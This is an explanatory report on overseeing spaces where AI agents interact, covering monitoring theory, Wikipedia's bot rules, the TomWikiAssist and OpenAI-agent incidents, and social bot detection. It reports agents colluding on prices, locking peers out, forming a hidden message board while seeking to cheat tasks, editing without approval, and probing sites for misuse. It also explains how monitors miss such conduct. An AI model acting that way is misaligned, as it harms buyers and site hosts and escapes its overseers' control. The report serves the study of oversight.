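# Overseeing spaces where AI agents interact without humans present

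## Agent-only spaces and the parts of an oversight system

An agent-only space is any place where AI agents read and answer one another without a human taking part. Some are forums or markets that people set up for this purpose. Others are ordinary services, such as a wiki or a file store, that agents have started using to communicate. Overseeing such a space means finding out what happens in it and being able to stop what should not happen, both of which are harder when no human is present.

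An AI agent is a language model that uses tools and takes many steps toward a goal without a person approving each one. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes how an agent works as a loop. The agent plans how to advance its task, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. The software around the model, which the report calls the harness, turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back to the model. A chatbot answers a question and waits, whereas an agent asked to sell a desk can write the listing, post it, read the offers and reply to them while its owner is asleep.

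The loop also explains how agents come to share a space. Whatever a tool returns becomes part of what the model reads next, and if another agent wrote that text, the two are in contact, whether or not anyone meant them to be. All it takes is a page, folder or database that one agent can write to and another can read. The resulting spaces fall into four kinds:

- forums that people built for agents, such as Moltbook;
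- improvised spaces, which nobody designed and which agents made out of a service meant for something else, such as DseWiki, a public wiki that agents took over, or the hidden message board inside the AI company OpenAI;
- agent teams that one company sets up, such as the 1,000 agents that shared a database while they wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem at the AI company Anthropic, as Martin reported in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026);
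- markets, where a buyer's agent might haggle with a seller's agent over the price of a hotel room.

How much anyone can do about trouble in such a space depends largely on who controls the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish deployments in which one organisation governs every agent, deployments in which several organisations accept common rules, and open environments with no central authority. A company's own team of agents is an example of the first, and a public forum is an example of the last. Improvised spaces fit this scheme badly. OpenAI's message board arose among agents that a single company governed, but a company can do little about a space it has not noticed.

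Agent markets could be designed or could emerge on their own. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect a large agent economy to emerge spontaneously, with few barriers between it and the human economy, unless someone designs it differently. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, writes that people will see only the outcome of most dealings between agents with different owners.

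### Who sees what

Three parties might oversee these spaces. The developer is the company that trained the agent's model. The operator is the person or organisation that started the agent and gave it its task. The host runs the site, server or market where agents meet. An AI company may fill all three roles when agents interact inside it, but in an open forum the three parties usually don't know one another.

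Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, point out that whoever runs a model as a service, usually its developer, can see all of an agent's inputs and outputs, while the provider of a website or tool sees only the requests that reach it. If the operator downloads a model and runs it on private hardware, the developer sees nothing.

In an invented case, three dealers in used office furniture each tell an agent to sell chairs overnight on a trading site at the best price it can get. In the evening the chairs cost £50. Each agent reads the public listings every few seconds and moves its price to match, and by morning all three ask £80.

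The buyers have paid £30 too much, but no party can see everything that happened. Each dealer, as operator, sees a good night's sales. The developer behind one of the agents has that agent's transcript, the record of its run, which may include its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. The transcript shows the agent matching a competitor's price, as shopkeepers do every day. The other two agents run on a rival company's model, so this developer doesn't have their transcripts. The host can see the three prices rising together to the penny, but it has no chain of thought to read and may not know that the accounts belong to agents or who owns them.

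### Identity, logging, monitoring, intervention

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), an interdisciplinary framework, defines human oversight as particular people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when its risks require it. Among agents of unknown origin, both monitoring and intervening require a way to tell who did what and a record of those actions. An oversight system for an agent-only space therefore has four parts: monitoring, intervention, identification and records.

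Identity covers who is acting and for whom. Chan and colleagues propose attaching identifiers to an agent's outputs, in the simplest case as a line in the header of each request to a website. An identifier can disclose only that an agent is acting, or it can point to a particular agent and carry a card with details of its user, its developer and the tools it may use. The legal paper *How to Count AIs* (2026) calls linking an AI's actions to the humans behind them the "thin" problem of AI identity, and finds that legal scholars do not always appreciate how hard it is. Thousands of agents may run on copies of one model. An agent can also start other agents, and Chan and colleagues knew of no method for detecting when one has done so.

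*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a February 2026 draft from the cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, asks how to bind an agent's identity to a human one. The project concentrates on agents inside enterprises and leaves out, for now, external agents from untrusted sources, the kind most likely to turn up in an open forum. A later NCCoE project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the work as soliciting comments.

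Logging involves deciding what to record and ensuring that the record can be trusted. A log may hold a daily summary or every input and output, down to changes in an agent's memory. Software has an advantage over human staff here because developers can build agents that automatically record their own activity in detail, as *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out. But an agent that writes its own record can leave things out. Log integrity is therefore separate from the amount of detail. It is the assurance that a record is complete and that nobody, especially the agents it describes, has altered it. Booth and colleagues list tamper-proof logging among their open questions.

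It helps if the record comes from something the agents cannot alter. In the Fermat team, each agent worked in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off so that nothing inside it can affect the outside world. Every request to the shared database passed through a gateway outside the sandboxes. Such a gateway can copy what passes through it before any agent can edit it.

Overseers also have to decide how long to keep the copy. Harm may surface long after an agent has stopped, so Chan and colleagues want some logs kept beyond that point. Privacy is a reason to delete logs sooner, because the log of an agent that handles someone's affairs is in effect a log of that person. By 2024 some companies were already promising business customers that they would keep no logs.

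A monitor is a person or program that reads agents' activity to flag harmful or forbidden behaviour. A program that reads in real time can block an action before it takes effect, but it can catch only what it recognises immediately, such as a leaked password or spending over a cap. Slower review of stored logs can find behaviour that nobody had thought to look for. Anthropic used both for the Fermat team. A classifier screened each command and file change before it took effect, and a separate monitor reviewed all the agents' actions offline. Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish human overseers who correct single outputs as they appear from those who study the system's behaviour over weeks and retrain or redesign it. They also include a layer of compliance staff who enforce laws and contracts.

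The last part of an oversight system is intervention, which covers who may act, on what, and how reversibly. An intervention right is the recognised power to slow, block, remove or shut down an agent or a whole space. Gaube and colleagues set two conditions for using this right well. The overseer must have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and there must be an available action that fits the situation and has acceptable drawbacks.

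On the chair market, the host could freeze the three listings at once and restore them if the suspicion proved wrong, but undoing the sales would be messier. Banning the accounts might achieve little, since a dealer can start a new agent with the same instructions and even the same memory. Each developer could cut off only its own customers. Stopping an agent is also risky if other systems depend on it. Chan and colleagues suggest holding a suspicious action until the user confirms it, much as banks suspend an account when they suspect fraud. Holds do harm mainly when the suspicion is wrong, and how often that happens depends on how well the monitor tells bad cases from harmless ones.

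### Monitoring as signal detection

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, a concept from the psychology of perception. The overseer looks for cues and gathers evidence until there is enough to justify stepping in. Monitoring can fail because the relevant cue never reaches the overseer, or because the overseer overlooks or misreads it.

Two numbers describe how well a monitor does:

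- Recall is the share of truly bad cases that it flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags.

Recall alone is a poor measure of a monitor, because a monitor that flags everything has a recall of 100 per cent. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which concerns tests of how well people check AI-assisted work, similarly warns that scoring people only on the errors they catch rewards them for being suspicious.

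The theory therefore separates sensitivity, the ability to tell bad from harmless, from the criterion, the amount of evidence a monitor requires before it flags. Writing z for the function that turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve:

d′ = z(recall) − z(false positive rate)

c = −½ [z(recall) + z(false positive rate)]

A higher d′ means better discrimination. A lower c means a readier hand on the alarm.

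Suppose agents on a forum post a million messages a day, of which 100 are truly bad, and a monitor has a recall of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent. Its d′ is about 3.6, which is very good. It catches 90 of the bad messages but also flags 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. Lowering the criterion until the false positive rate reaches 5 per cent, with d′ unchanged, raises recall to about 97.5 per cent. The monitor then catches seven or eight more bad messages a day and raises about 40,000 more false alarms.

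The right threshold for flagging a message depends on how rare bad messages are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, and correct decisions bring no added benefit, flagging a message on this forum is worthwhile only when the evidence is about 10,000 times likelier to come from a bad message than from a harmless one. If a miss is a thousand times as harmful as a false alarm, a ratio of about ten is enough. So a monitor whose flags trigger a brief hold can use a lower threshold than one whose flags shut agents down.

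Giving overseers more to read will not necessarily improve their judgement. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) concerns language models that act as overseers by accepting or rejecting a recommendation. It argues that longer traces of the work behind the recommendation are more burdensome to check and make these overseers more likely to reject it, even when the work is sound. In the terms above, longer traces lower c without necessarily raising d′.

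A harder problem in applying the framework to agent-only spaces is deciding what counts as one case. Gaube and colleagues developed it around examples like a radiologist checking an AI's reading of a scan, where the case is obvious. In an agent-only space, somebody has to decide whether a case is a message, a transcript or a whole group's conduct over a week. A monitor could judge every message in the chair market correctly and still miss the overcharging. Gaube and colleagues concede that the kind of real-time oversight they describe may be infeasible for systems of many interacting agents, which may need guardrails before deployment.

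### What changes when no human is present

On a site for people, overseers learn of some problems without searching for them, because members who lose money or receive threats can complain. Agents may not complain. As of August 2026, Anderson knew of no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the group behind OpenAI's message board (*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*). One possible reason is that the agents most likely to find the board were already looking for ways to cheat on their tasks.

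An overseer who relies on agents to report conflicts will hear about some but miss others. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave three agents conflicting instructions for the same piece of software. In some runs, the agents made a truce and asked for a human to intervene. In others, one agent ended the dispute by locking the rest out.

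Agents can also act too fast for people to review what they do. In another of the company's experiments, agents had to manage job queues on a system with limited capacity. They flooded it with up to 30 automatic requests a second, and one run produced 2.4 million requests for 117 accepted jobs. A person reading one request a second would need nearly four weeks to read them all. Programs can keep pace, as the classifier did in the Fermat team, but there one company controlled the agents, their sandboxes and the database. A forum's host sees the posts but little of what the agents do before or after posting.

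Harm can also arise without appearing in any single message. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a pricing game, each with the same wholesale cost and each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on price floors by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anderson argues more generally that safety properties often fail to carry over from individual agents to a group. Bariach (2026) likewise argues in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* that agents that each act in line with human values do not necessarily do so as a group.

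Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024 that monitors combine information from several agents and raise a flag when, for instance, their prices move together. This would have caught the chair dealers' agents. It would also produce false positives, because agents that run on the same model tend to make the same choices without any contact. In one Anthropic run, 18 of 30 agents gave a branch of their code the same name. Prices that move together may therefore indicate collusion, meaning cooperation between agents that the people responsible have not allowed and would not want, or they may come from agents on the same model responding alike to the same situation. Buyers pay the same in both cases, but closing a channel between agents helps only if they were using one. Determining which explanation is right on the chair market would require both the host's price records and chains of thought held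 by two competing developers.

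## Wikipedia's rules for bots

Three companies and a host each held part of the chair market's record, whereas Wikipedia keeps every edit in a single public record. The first Wikipedia bot, a program that edits pages automatically, appeared in 2002, so volunteers have had more than twenty years to work out rules for such software. People edit alongside the bots, so Wikipedia as a whole is not an agent-only space, but bots often follow one another across pages that few people watch.

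### How a bot gets permission

English Wikipedia's bot policy counts a program as a bot if it can keep running after launch without further human decisions. As of 2024, the policy gave three reasons for strictness: bots can edit far faster than people, each bot edit gets less scrutiny, and a faulty bot can cause severe disruption.

Someone who wants to run a bot first opens a separate account for it, usually with a name ending in "Bot". The account's user page must identify the operator's own Wikipedia account and describe the bot's task, schedule and speed. Operators don't have to give their legal names. Wikipedia relies instead on their reputation as editors, so applicants should be in good standing and have experience of the kind of work they propose to automate. Operators are responsible for everything their bots do. They must repair any damage and reply promptly to questions, and they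 should not reply from the bot's account.

The operator then files a request with the Bot Approvals Group, a panel of technically skilled volunteers approved by the community. The request must state precisely what the bot will do and show that other editors want it done. Anyone may comment. A member of the group typically allows a short trial, during which the operator checks the bot's edits and fixes its mistakes. If the trial goes well, the group approves that task. A completely new task usually needs a new request. One editor quoted in the policy compares approval to a driving licence, which even good drivers need and which doesn't permit them to speed.

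Approved bots get a "bot" flag, which exempts them from some of the wiki software's technical limits and hides their edits by default from the list of recent changes. Volunteers examine a bot closely before approving it and then largely stop watching it. An unapproved program editing from an ordinary account is still subject to those limits, and its edits stay in the list that volunteers patrol.

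By convention, a bot makes no more than 20 edits a minute unless the Bot Approvals Group explicitly allows more. At that rate, a bot could make 28,800 edits a day, far more than a volunteer could check one by one. Bots on trial, and approved bots with no urgent task, should therefore run slowly enough for people to review their edits when necessary. Operators can also set a bot to slow down when Wikipedia's database servers fall behind.

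Wikipedia's software saves each edit with its time, the account that made it and a short summary of the change. An ordinary bot cannot rewrite this history, so Wikipedia has good log integrity for edits. It has no public record of who has read a page.

Editors who notice a small fault in a bot are supposed to write to its operator. If the fault is serious, they should try the stop button that many operators put on the bot's user page. If there is no button or the matter is urgent, they should ask for a block. Any administrator can block a bot that runs without approval or outside the terms of its approval. The Bot Approvals Group can withdraw its approval but has no authority over the operator's behaviour. Disputes about that go through Wikipedia's ordinary dispute process.

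### Do bots fight?

Wikipedia approves each bot separately, so two bots that each passed their trials might still work against each other. In 2017, two groups of researchers disagreed about how often this happens.

*Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) studied reverts in 13 language editions of Wikipedia between 2001 and 2010. A revert is an edit that undoes someone's change by restoring an earlier version of the page. On English Wikipedia, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times over the ten years, while the average human editor reverted other humans about three times. The figure for bots was 24 on German Wikipedia and 185 on Portuguese. Some pairs of bots went on undoing each other's work for years, with reverts typically about a month apart. The researchers attributed this slow pace to bots working through articles in sequence and to limits on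 their editing speed.

The totals are hard to compare because bots edit so much more than people do. Geiger and Halfaker (2017) raised a more basic objection in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*. They repeated the analysis, adding data from later years, and examined what the bots were doing when they reverted each other. Much of it was routine maintenance. For example, when editors rename an article, a bot updates the old addresses that lead to it. If the editors later restore the original name, another bot changes those addresses back. This counts as one bot reverting another, even though neither has malfunctioned and their operators have no disagreement. Geiger and Halfaker concluded that the overwhelming majority of the supposed fights were routine and often collaborative work, though they did find some real conflicts.

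Geiger and Halfaker's reading is more convincing because it rests on what the edits were for. A monitor that flagged every revert between bots would have a very high false positive rate. They could sort the reverts by looking for patterns in the edit summaries, which the bot policy requires to be informative. This would have been much harder with only a log of the page changes. The method assumes the summaries are honest, which is reasonable for bots whose operators could lose approval to run them.

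### ClueBot NG and the price of a mistake

Wikipedia's bot policy bars unsupervised bots from making edits that normally require a human to judge context. This includes spelling corrections, because a program cannot anticipate every case where an unusual spelling is correct. The community can make an exception by agreeing on an acceptable error rate, and the policy gives vandalism removal as an example.

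ClueBot NG, a bot that volunteers have run since 2010, uses a neural network trained on labelled edits to score how likely each new edit is to be vandalism. It reverts the edit if the score passes a threshold. The operators choose the false positive rate they will accept, and the program calculates the threshold that gives that rate on labelled edits that weren't used in training. According to the bot's documentation, it catches about 40 per cent of vandalism at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, and about 55 per cent at a rate of 0.25 per cent.

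Suppose 500 out of 10,000 edits are vandalism. At the stricter setting, ClueBot NG removes 200 of them and wrongly reverts nine or ten good edits. At the looser setting, it removes 275 and wrongly reverts about 24. The sensitivity d′ hardly changes, from 2.8 at the stricter setting to 2.9 at the looser one, so the operators are mainly choosing how many good edits to wrongly revert for each extra act of vandalism removed.

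A monitor that misses 60 per cent of the bad cases is good enough here because people and other tools catch much of what the bot misses, and because a wrongly reverted editor can restore the edit with a click. The low false positive rate also matters because a newcomer whose first contribution is reverted within seconds may not make another. But the bot learned from edits that people had labelled as vandalism, and competent prose from a language model doesn't look much like those edits.

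### TomWikiAssist

In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing English Wikipedia. *TomWikiAssist*, an article on The Wikipedian, a blog about Wikipedia, gives the fullest account of the case. The editor was an AI agent that ran on Anthropic's model Claude and used a program called OpenClaw to act on its own. It wrote several new articles, including one about Long Bets that might have passed a casual review. Volunteers who check every new article recognised the writing as machine-made and flagged it on 6 March. The agent then disclosed on its user page that it was an AI.

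IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) identifies the agent's operator as Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of Covexent. The agent wrote on its talk page, where other editors could question it, that it had not applied for bot approval, and it described going ahead without it as a plausible interpretation of the rules. An administrator blocked it for editing without approval.

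An application would probably have failed. Applicants must state precisely what a bot will do, but this agent said it chose its own subjects. The policy also forbids unsupervised bots from correcting spelling, which takes far less judgement of context than writing an encyclopedia article. The rules justified blocking the agent, but its operator had little reason to apply for approval.

An editor also tried to stop the agent by posting a string of characters designed to set off a safety feature in Claude, and the agent went silent. When an editor used the string again some days later, it had no effect. That editor then found evidence in the agent's public code that the operator had changed the code in the meantime. The string depended on the agent's software, which the operator controlled, but neither the operator nor the agent could lift the block, because it was in Wikipedia's software.

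Blocked accounts can usually still write on their own talk pages. TomWikiAssist used its page to complain about one editor's conduct, and lost access to that page too. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* reports that it then protested on a blog that it had chosen its topics and cited verifiable sources. It also posted on Moltbook, the forum for agents. It is unclear how much of this was the agent's own initiative. According to Gizmodo, Jacobs admitted that he "might have suggested" writing about the experience, and he called the ban an overreaction.

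Some editors suspected that TomWikiAssist was a person playing a prank. One of them replied that it made no difference, since Wikipedia would have to respond the same way to an agent and to a human pretending to be one. The bot policy already takes this approach to fast or careless editing. Disruptive edits must stop, whether a program, a person or a person with a script made them.

The agent had also volunteered what it said was its operator's full name. Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing editors' real identities, and nobody could tell at first whether the name was correct. An agent can invent an operator or name the wrong person. Linking a bot account to an established editor's account avoids the problem, because that editor can confirm or deny the link.

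Before TomWikiAssist appeared, editors had been debating what protection they had against AI agents, in a thread that grew to more than 140 comments. Some thought the rule on bot-like editing was enough. Others objected that an agent can work at a human pace and volume, as TomWikiAssist did, and so never look like a bot. On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had ignored warnings and had not disclosed what it was. An administrator blocked it too. Ilyas Lebleu, an editor quoted in Gadget Review's *AI Agent Gets Banned From Wikipedia*, said editors had been lucky that TomWikiAssist was "operating in the open".

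### Banning the text instead of the agent

Later in March 2026, English Wikipedia adopted Lebleu's proposal for a stricter rule on text from language models. The previous guideline, which Willison (2025) quotes, said only that language models should not generate new articles from scratch. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) explains that the new rule extends the ban to existing articles. Editors may still ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. IBTimes UK, which calls the rule a policy, reports a vote of 40 to 2 and says that translation with human oversight also remains allowed.

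This rule concerns the text, so it applies whether or not an operator has come forward. It is hard to enforce because a careful agent, or a person who edits a model's output, can avoid the signs of AI writing listed in a guide that volunteers have compiled. The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's community newspaper, published a graph in which edits by accounts blocked for using language models doubled about every 100 days, a pace that would multiply them by about twelve in a year. But the graph includes only accounts that administrators had blocked, so the growth could reflect more machine-written text, stricter enforcement or both.

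A softer approach would be to have contributors say how they used AI. *Proposed tagging system for AI involvement* (Bayer, June 2026) describes a plan to do this with tags on individual edits. Tags would let patrollers check declared AI work first, but someone who expects a declared edit to be deleted has a reason to leave the tag off. The March rule strengthens that reason, because an agent that writes articles now faces a near-certain block if it identifies itself but might go unnoticed if it doesn't.

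### The Wikimedia Foundation's report of October 2026

These rules concern edits, but agents can do other things to a website. On 5 October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia and its sister projects, published a statement by its product and technology chief, Selena Deckelmann, about agents that it believed OpenAI had operated. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, wrote that the Foundation began investigating after reports that agents were trying to break into other websites.

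The Wikimedia Foundation found that OpenAI's agents had edited several of its wikis without the approval that bots need. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the Foundation's statement that none of the edits were on pages "with visibility to general readers". Almost all were tests on practice pages. A few, which the Foundation called potentially malicious, were attempts to misuse a citation tool to fetch data from other sites. English Wikipedia's policy lets bot operators make a small number of test edits on practice pages without approval and from any account, so a volunteer who saw one of the harmless-looking edits there would have had little reason to investigate.

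The second finding concerned Etherpad, a public note-taking tool that the Foundation hosts. Some agents tried and failed to misuse it, and others wrote notes there about their tasks. If agents had read and answered one another's notes, the tool would have become an improvised space for them to interact. The Foundation saw no sign that agents had used the notes to coordinate.

The third was traffic. The agents sent millions of automated requests, crawled millions of pages and made hundreds of thousands of queries to a service that searches Wikidata, the database of facts behind Wikipedia. According to the statement, this traffic "may have contributed" to a partial outage of the query service in May. Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026), citing the Foundation's incident record, reports that half of outside queries timed out and that six servers supplied data more than 20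 hours old.

The edits are the best documented of the findings, because the Foundation published a list of them that outsiders can compare with the public page histories. The Foundation also reported no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data. It judged that OpenAI ran the agents, but Januschewsky (2026), in *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia*, noted a week later that the company had not confirmed this. OpenAI didn't answer Greig's questions. According to press reports that Januschewsky cites, it was analysing the activity with the Foundation and had not been able to verify that its agents played a part in the outage. The cause of the outage therefore remains unresolved. It is also uncertain, though less so, whether the agents coordinated, since agents that left notes on Etherpad could have been in contact somewhere the Foundation cannot see.

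Nearly five months passed between the outage and the statement. The bot policy already forbids bots to download large parts of Wikipedia page by page and directs them to ready-made copies of the database. Volunteers can't use page histories to enforce this rule, because the histories don't show who has been reading. Only the Foundation has the server records, and it complained about the effort needed to trace the activity. It asked AI companies to make their agents easy for site owners to identify, so that the owners could decide how to deal with them.

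### Which rules need an operator

The bot policy depends on operators coming forward, which is what the Foundation was asking for. The separate account, the task description, the trial, the stop button and the duty to repair damage all require an operator who has done so, as does the limit of 20 edits a minute, which operators apply to their own bots. These rules have worked for Wikipedia's bots because most operators are editors who want to keep editing. An AI company whose agents reach the site during some other task has no standing as an editor to lose, and may not know that they are there.

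The remaining rules work without an operator. The software records every edit and puts technical limits on accounts that lack the bot flag. Any editor can revert a bad change, and any administrator can block the account that made it. The ban on machine-written text and the rule on bot-like editing apply to undeclared agents as well as declared ones. These rules were enough in the case of TomWikiAssist. Volunteers flagged it within days, and the block held even after the operator changed the agent's code.

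These rules need people to enforce them, though. English Wikipedia has volunteers who look at every new article, but DseWiki, which Fortune (2026) describes as largely dormant, had only one moderator when agents took it over. A block applies to an account, so an operator who has never come forward can open another. Volunteers can also act only on what they notice. They recognised TomWikiAssist by its prose, which is a weak way to find agents that write better or leave no text. Social media companies, whose users rarely declare their bots, have had to look for other signs, such as the timing of posts and the links between accounts.

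## Bot detection on social media

Platforms and researchers have tried several ways to tell from outside which social media accounts are run by software. They call an account a social bot if software controls at least part of what it does. *Social Bots* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2017 estimate that 9 to 15 per cent of active Twitter accounts were bots. Every detection method has assumed that people and software differ in some way.

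### Tests and decoys

A CAPTCHA is a short puzzle, such as reading distorted letters, that a visitor must solve before a website lets them continue. Its designers assume that people can solve it easily and programs can't. They also assume that whoever solves it will be the one using the site afterward, but a person can solve it and then hand the account to a program.

*Using Paradata and Manual Review to Detect Automated Online Research Survey Participation* (Boon and Maxwell, 2023) describes a study in which bots probably got past a CAPTCHA. The researchers recruited family carers of people with dementia through Facebook groups, and participants enrolled suspiciously fast. The researchers identified likely bots by comparing how long each survey took with the times of known human respondents, and by looking for email addresses made of long strings of letters and digits.

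Bot detection failures are hard to learn from. *Using Epidemiological Test Diagnostics to Select Fraud Detection Methods* examines survey responses from 2023. The study could not explain why reCAPTCHA, a widely used test, caught some fraudulent responses and missed others, because the technology is proprietary.

Researchers have also set up decoy accounts that ordinary users have no reason to contact, and treated any account that contacted them as a probable bot. Lee, Eoff and Caverlee used decoys to collect 15,483 bots and published the collection in 2011. Decoys only attract bots that approach strangers, so they would miss a bot that exists to inflate one politician's follower count.

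Such collections were useful mainly for training classifiers, programs that learn from labelled accounts how to sort new ones. But the labels go out of date. Sayyadiharikandeh, Varol and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers*, inspected 50 accounts that existing datasets listed as human but their new classifier rated as bots. Most of the labels were no longer accurate. Some accounts had not posted for years, and others now posted spam or were controlled by outside apps.

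### How Botometer scores an account

Botometer, from Indiana University, was the classifier that social scientists used most. *BotOrNot* (Davis, Varol and colleagues, 2016) described it under its original name, two years after its release. By 2020 it was handling more than half a million queries a day.

Botometer took the name of a Twitter account and fetched the account's profile, its recent posts and recent posts that mentioned it. From these it calculated more than 1,000 features, each a number that describes the account. One is the ratio of accounts it follows to accounts that follow it, which tends to be high for fake followers. Others measure how much the time between posts varies and how diverse the vocabulary is.

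Botometer then passed the features to a random forest, a large set of decision trees. Each tree applies a sequence of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the account is less than a year old, and then votes "bot" or "human". The trees differ because each is trained on a different random sample of the labelled accounts. The score is the share of trees that vote "bot", so an account scores 0.76 if 76 of 100 trees do.

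Many users took such a score to mean a 76 per cent chance that the account was a bot. As Yang and colleagues explain, it means no such thing. Version 3 therefore added a separate figure for that probability, which it calculated with Bayes' rule:

P(bot | score) = P(bot) × P(score | bot) / P(score)

P(bot) is the base rate, the share of all accounts that are bots. The developers set it at 15 per cent. Suppose a score is nine times as common among bots as among people. With a base rate of 15 per cent, an account with that score has a 61 per cent chance of being a bot. If only 1 per cent of accounts are bots, the chance is 8 per cent.

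### Base rates and Botometer's critics

The same arithmetic applies to a list of flagged accounts. Suppose a detector has a recall of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 5 per cent, and someone runs it on 10,000 accounts:

| Share of accounts that are bots | Bots flagged | People flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 15% | 1,350 | 425 | 76% |
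| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |

The last column is the detector's precision. Researchers often test detectors on datasets with similar numbers of bots and people, where this one would look excellent. On a site where 1 per cent of accounts are bots, about 85 per cent of the accounts it flagged would belong to people. It would need a false positive rate of about 0.9 per cent for even half of the flagged accounts to be bots.

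For *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) collected accounts' scores from Botometer version 3 every day for three months in 2019. They could analyse 4,134 of the accounts, which belonged to members of the US Congress and the German parliament, openly labelled bots, and people and bots from Botometer's own training data. The politicians and labelled bots, a little under half of the total, were easy for a person to classify.

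Botometer's AUC on the whole set was 0.85, meaning that a randomly chosen bot had an 85 per cent chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen person. AUC doesn't depend on how rare bots are, so it can't show what share of flags will be wrong. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser therefore resampled their data to contain 15 per cent bots and flagged every account that scored above 0.76, a threshold from an earlier study of German parties' followers. Only 59 per cent of the flagged accounts were bots, and the method found only 20 per cent of the bots. When the human accounts were those of German politicians, those figures fell to 24 per cent and 10 per cent.

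The overall figures imply a false positive rate of only about 2.5 per cent. If 1 per cent of accounts were bots, a detector with that rate and the same recall would be correct for about 8 per cent of the accounts it flagged as bots. The scores were also unstable. Over the three months, 27 per cent of the accounts in one set of bots scored both above and below the threshold, so a study's list of bots could depend on the day the researchers ran the detector.

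Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues, who developed Botometer, replied to an early version of this criticism. They agreed that the tool made mistakes and said that version 4 fixed some of them. But they thought Rauchfleisch and Kaiser had probably overstated the false positives by assuming that no politician's account was automated, when media teams often run such accounts with scheduling software. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser answered this objection for this sample by checking all 27 politicians whom Botometer had misclassified at that threshold. Only one showed any automation, which was that her Facebook posts also went out on Twitter. Most of the others had hardly been active.

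The developers also noted that the test excluded accounts Twitter had since suspended. This objection is harder to dismiss, because the bots among those accounts may have been easier to detect.

Version 4 uses a separate classifier for each kind of bot, because different features identify a spammer and a fake follower. Across six test datasets, it raised average recall from 42 to 84 per cent and precision from 52 to 64 per cent. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser agreed that it was better but thought several problems remained, including too little training data in languages other than English.

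Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) were harsher in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*. They inspected hundreds of accounts that published studies had counted as social bots and found none that were. Part of this disagreement is about definitions. Gallwitz and Kreil define a social bot as an automated account that someone runs maliciously to manipulate opinion, whereas Botometer's developers count any account that software partly controls. Scheduling posts might make a politician's account a bot under the second definition but not the first.

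Yang and colleagues advise researchers to compare the distributions of scores for different groups of accounts instead of choosing a threshold. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser reject this too, because datasets with the same share of bots produced differently shaped distributions. Their evidence is strong enough that a bot count from version 3 deserves little trust unless someone has checked a sample by hand.

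### Language models and the loss of data

Botometer judged accounts partly by their writing, but language models have made writing less informative. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (Katyal, 2026) compared two classifiers on 2,432 labelled Twitter accounts, one using only text and the other only account history, such as the account's age and number of followers. When Katyal edited the bots' posts to match people's use of links, hashtags and capitals, the text classifier's AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.79. When Katyal shifted the bots' text features towards those of human accounts, it fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. The history classifier's AUC stayed at about 0.98.

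The history classifier's result offers limited reassurance, because rewriting posts can't change an account's age. The rewriting was also done by fixed rules, not a language model. Bots in the sample were easier to identify because 46 per cent of the human accounts had Twitter's verified badge, compared with about 1 per cent of the bots, and people can now buy the badge. Katyal acknowledges that operators can buy old accounts or let new ones age. Ferrara (2023), in *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT*, had already warned that bots were also learning to imitate human behaviour, which weakens signals such as posting patterns.

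Researchers lost most of their data in 2023, when Twitter, now X, ended free access to the interface that outside programs used to fetch posts and profiles. Kai-Cheng Yang, who led Botometer's development, told Tech Policy Press, for *Twitter API changes set to disrupt public interest research*, that even a very low price would "destroy our current model". According to *Botometer X Python API*, which carries a June 2024 notice from OSoMe, the Indiana University group that runs the tool, Botometer now works in archival mode. Its scores are based on data from before June 2023, so it has none for accounts that people or agents have opened since. Users can still submit their own data for scoring.

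They would have to get that data first. *Post-Post-API Age* (2025) gives X's prices as $100 a month for 10,000 posts and $5,000 a month for a million. Lists of an account's followers used to be free, but *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025) reports that X now offers them only to customers paying at least $42,000 a month. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025) points out that without current data, nobody outside the company can reliably check how well a detector works on today's accounts.

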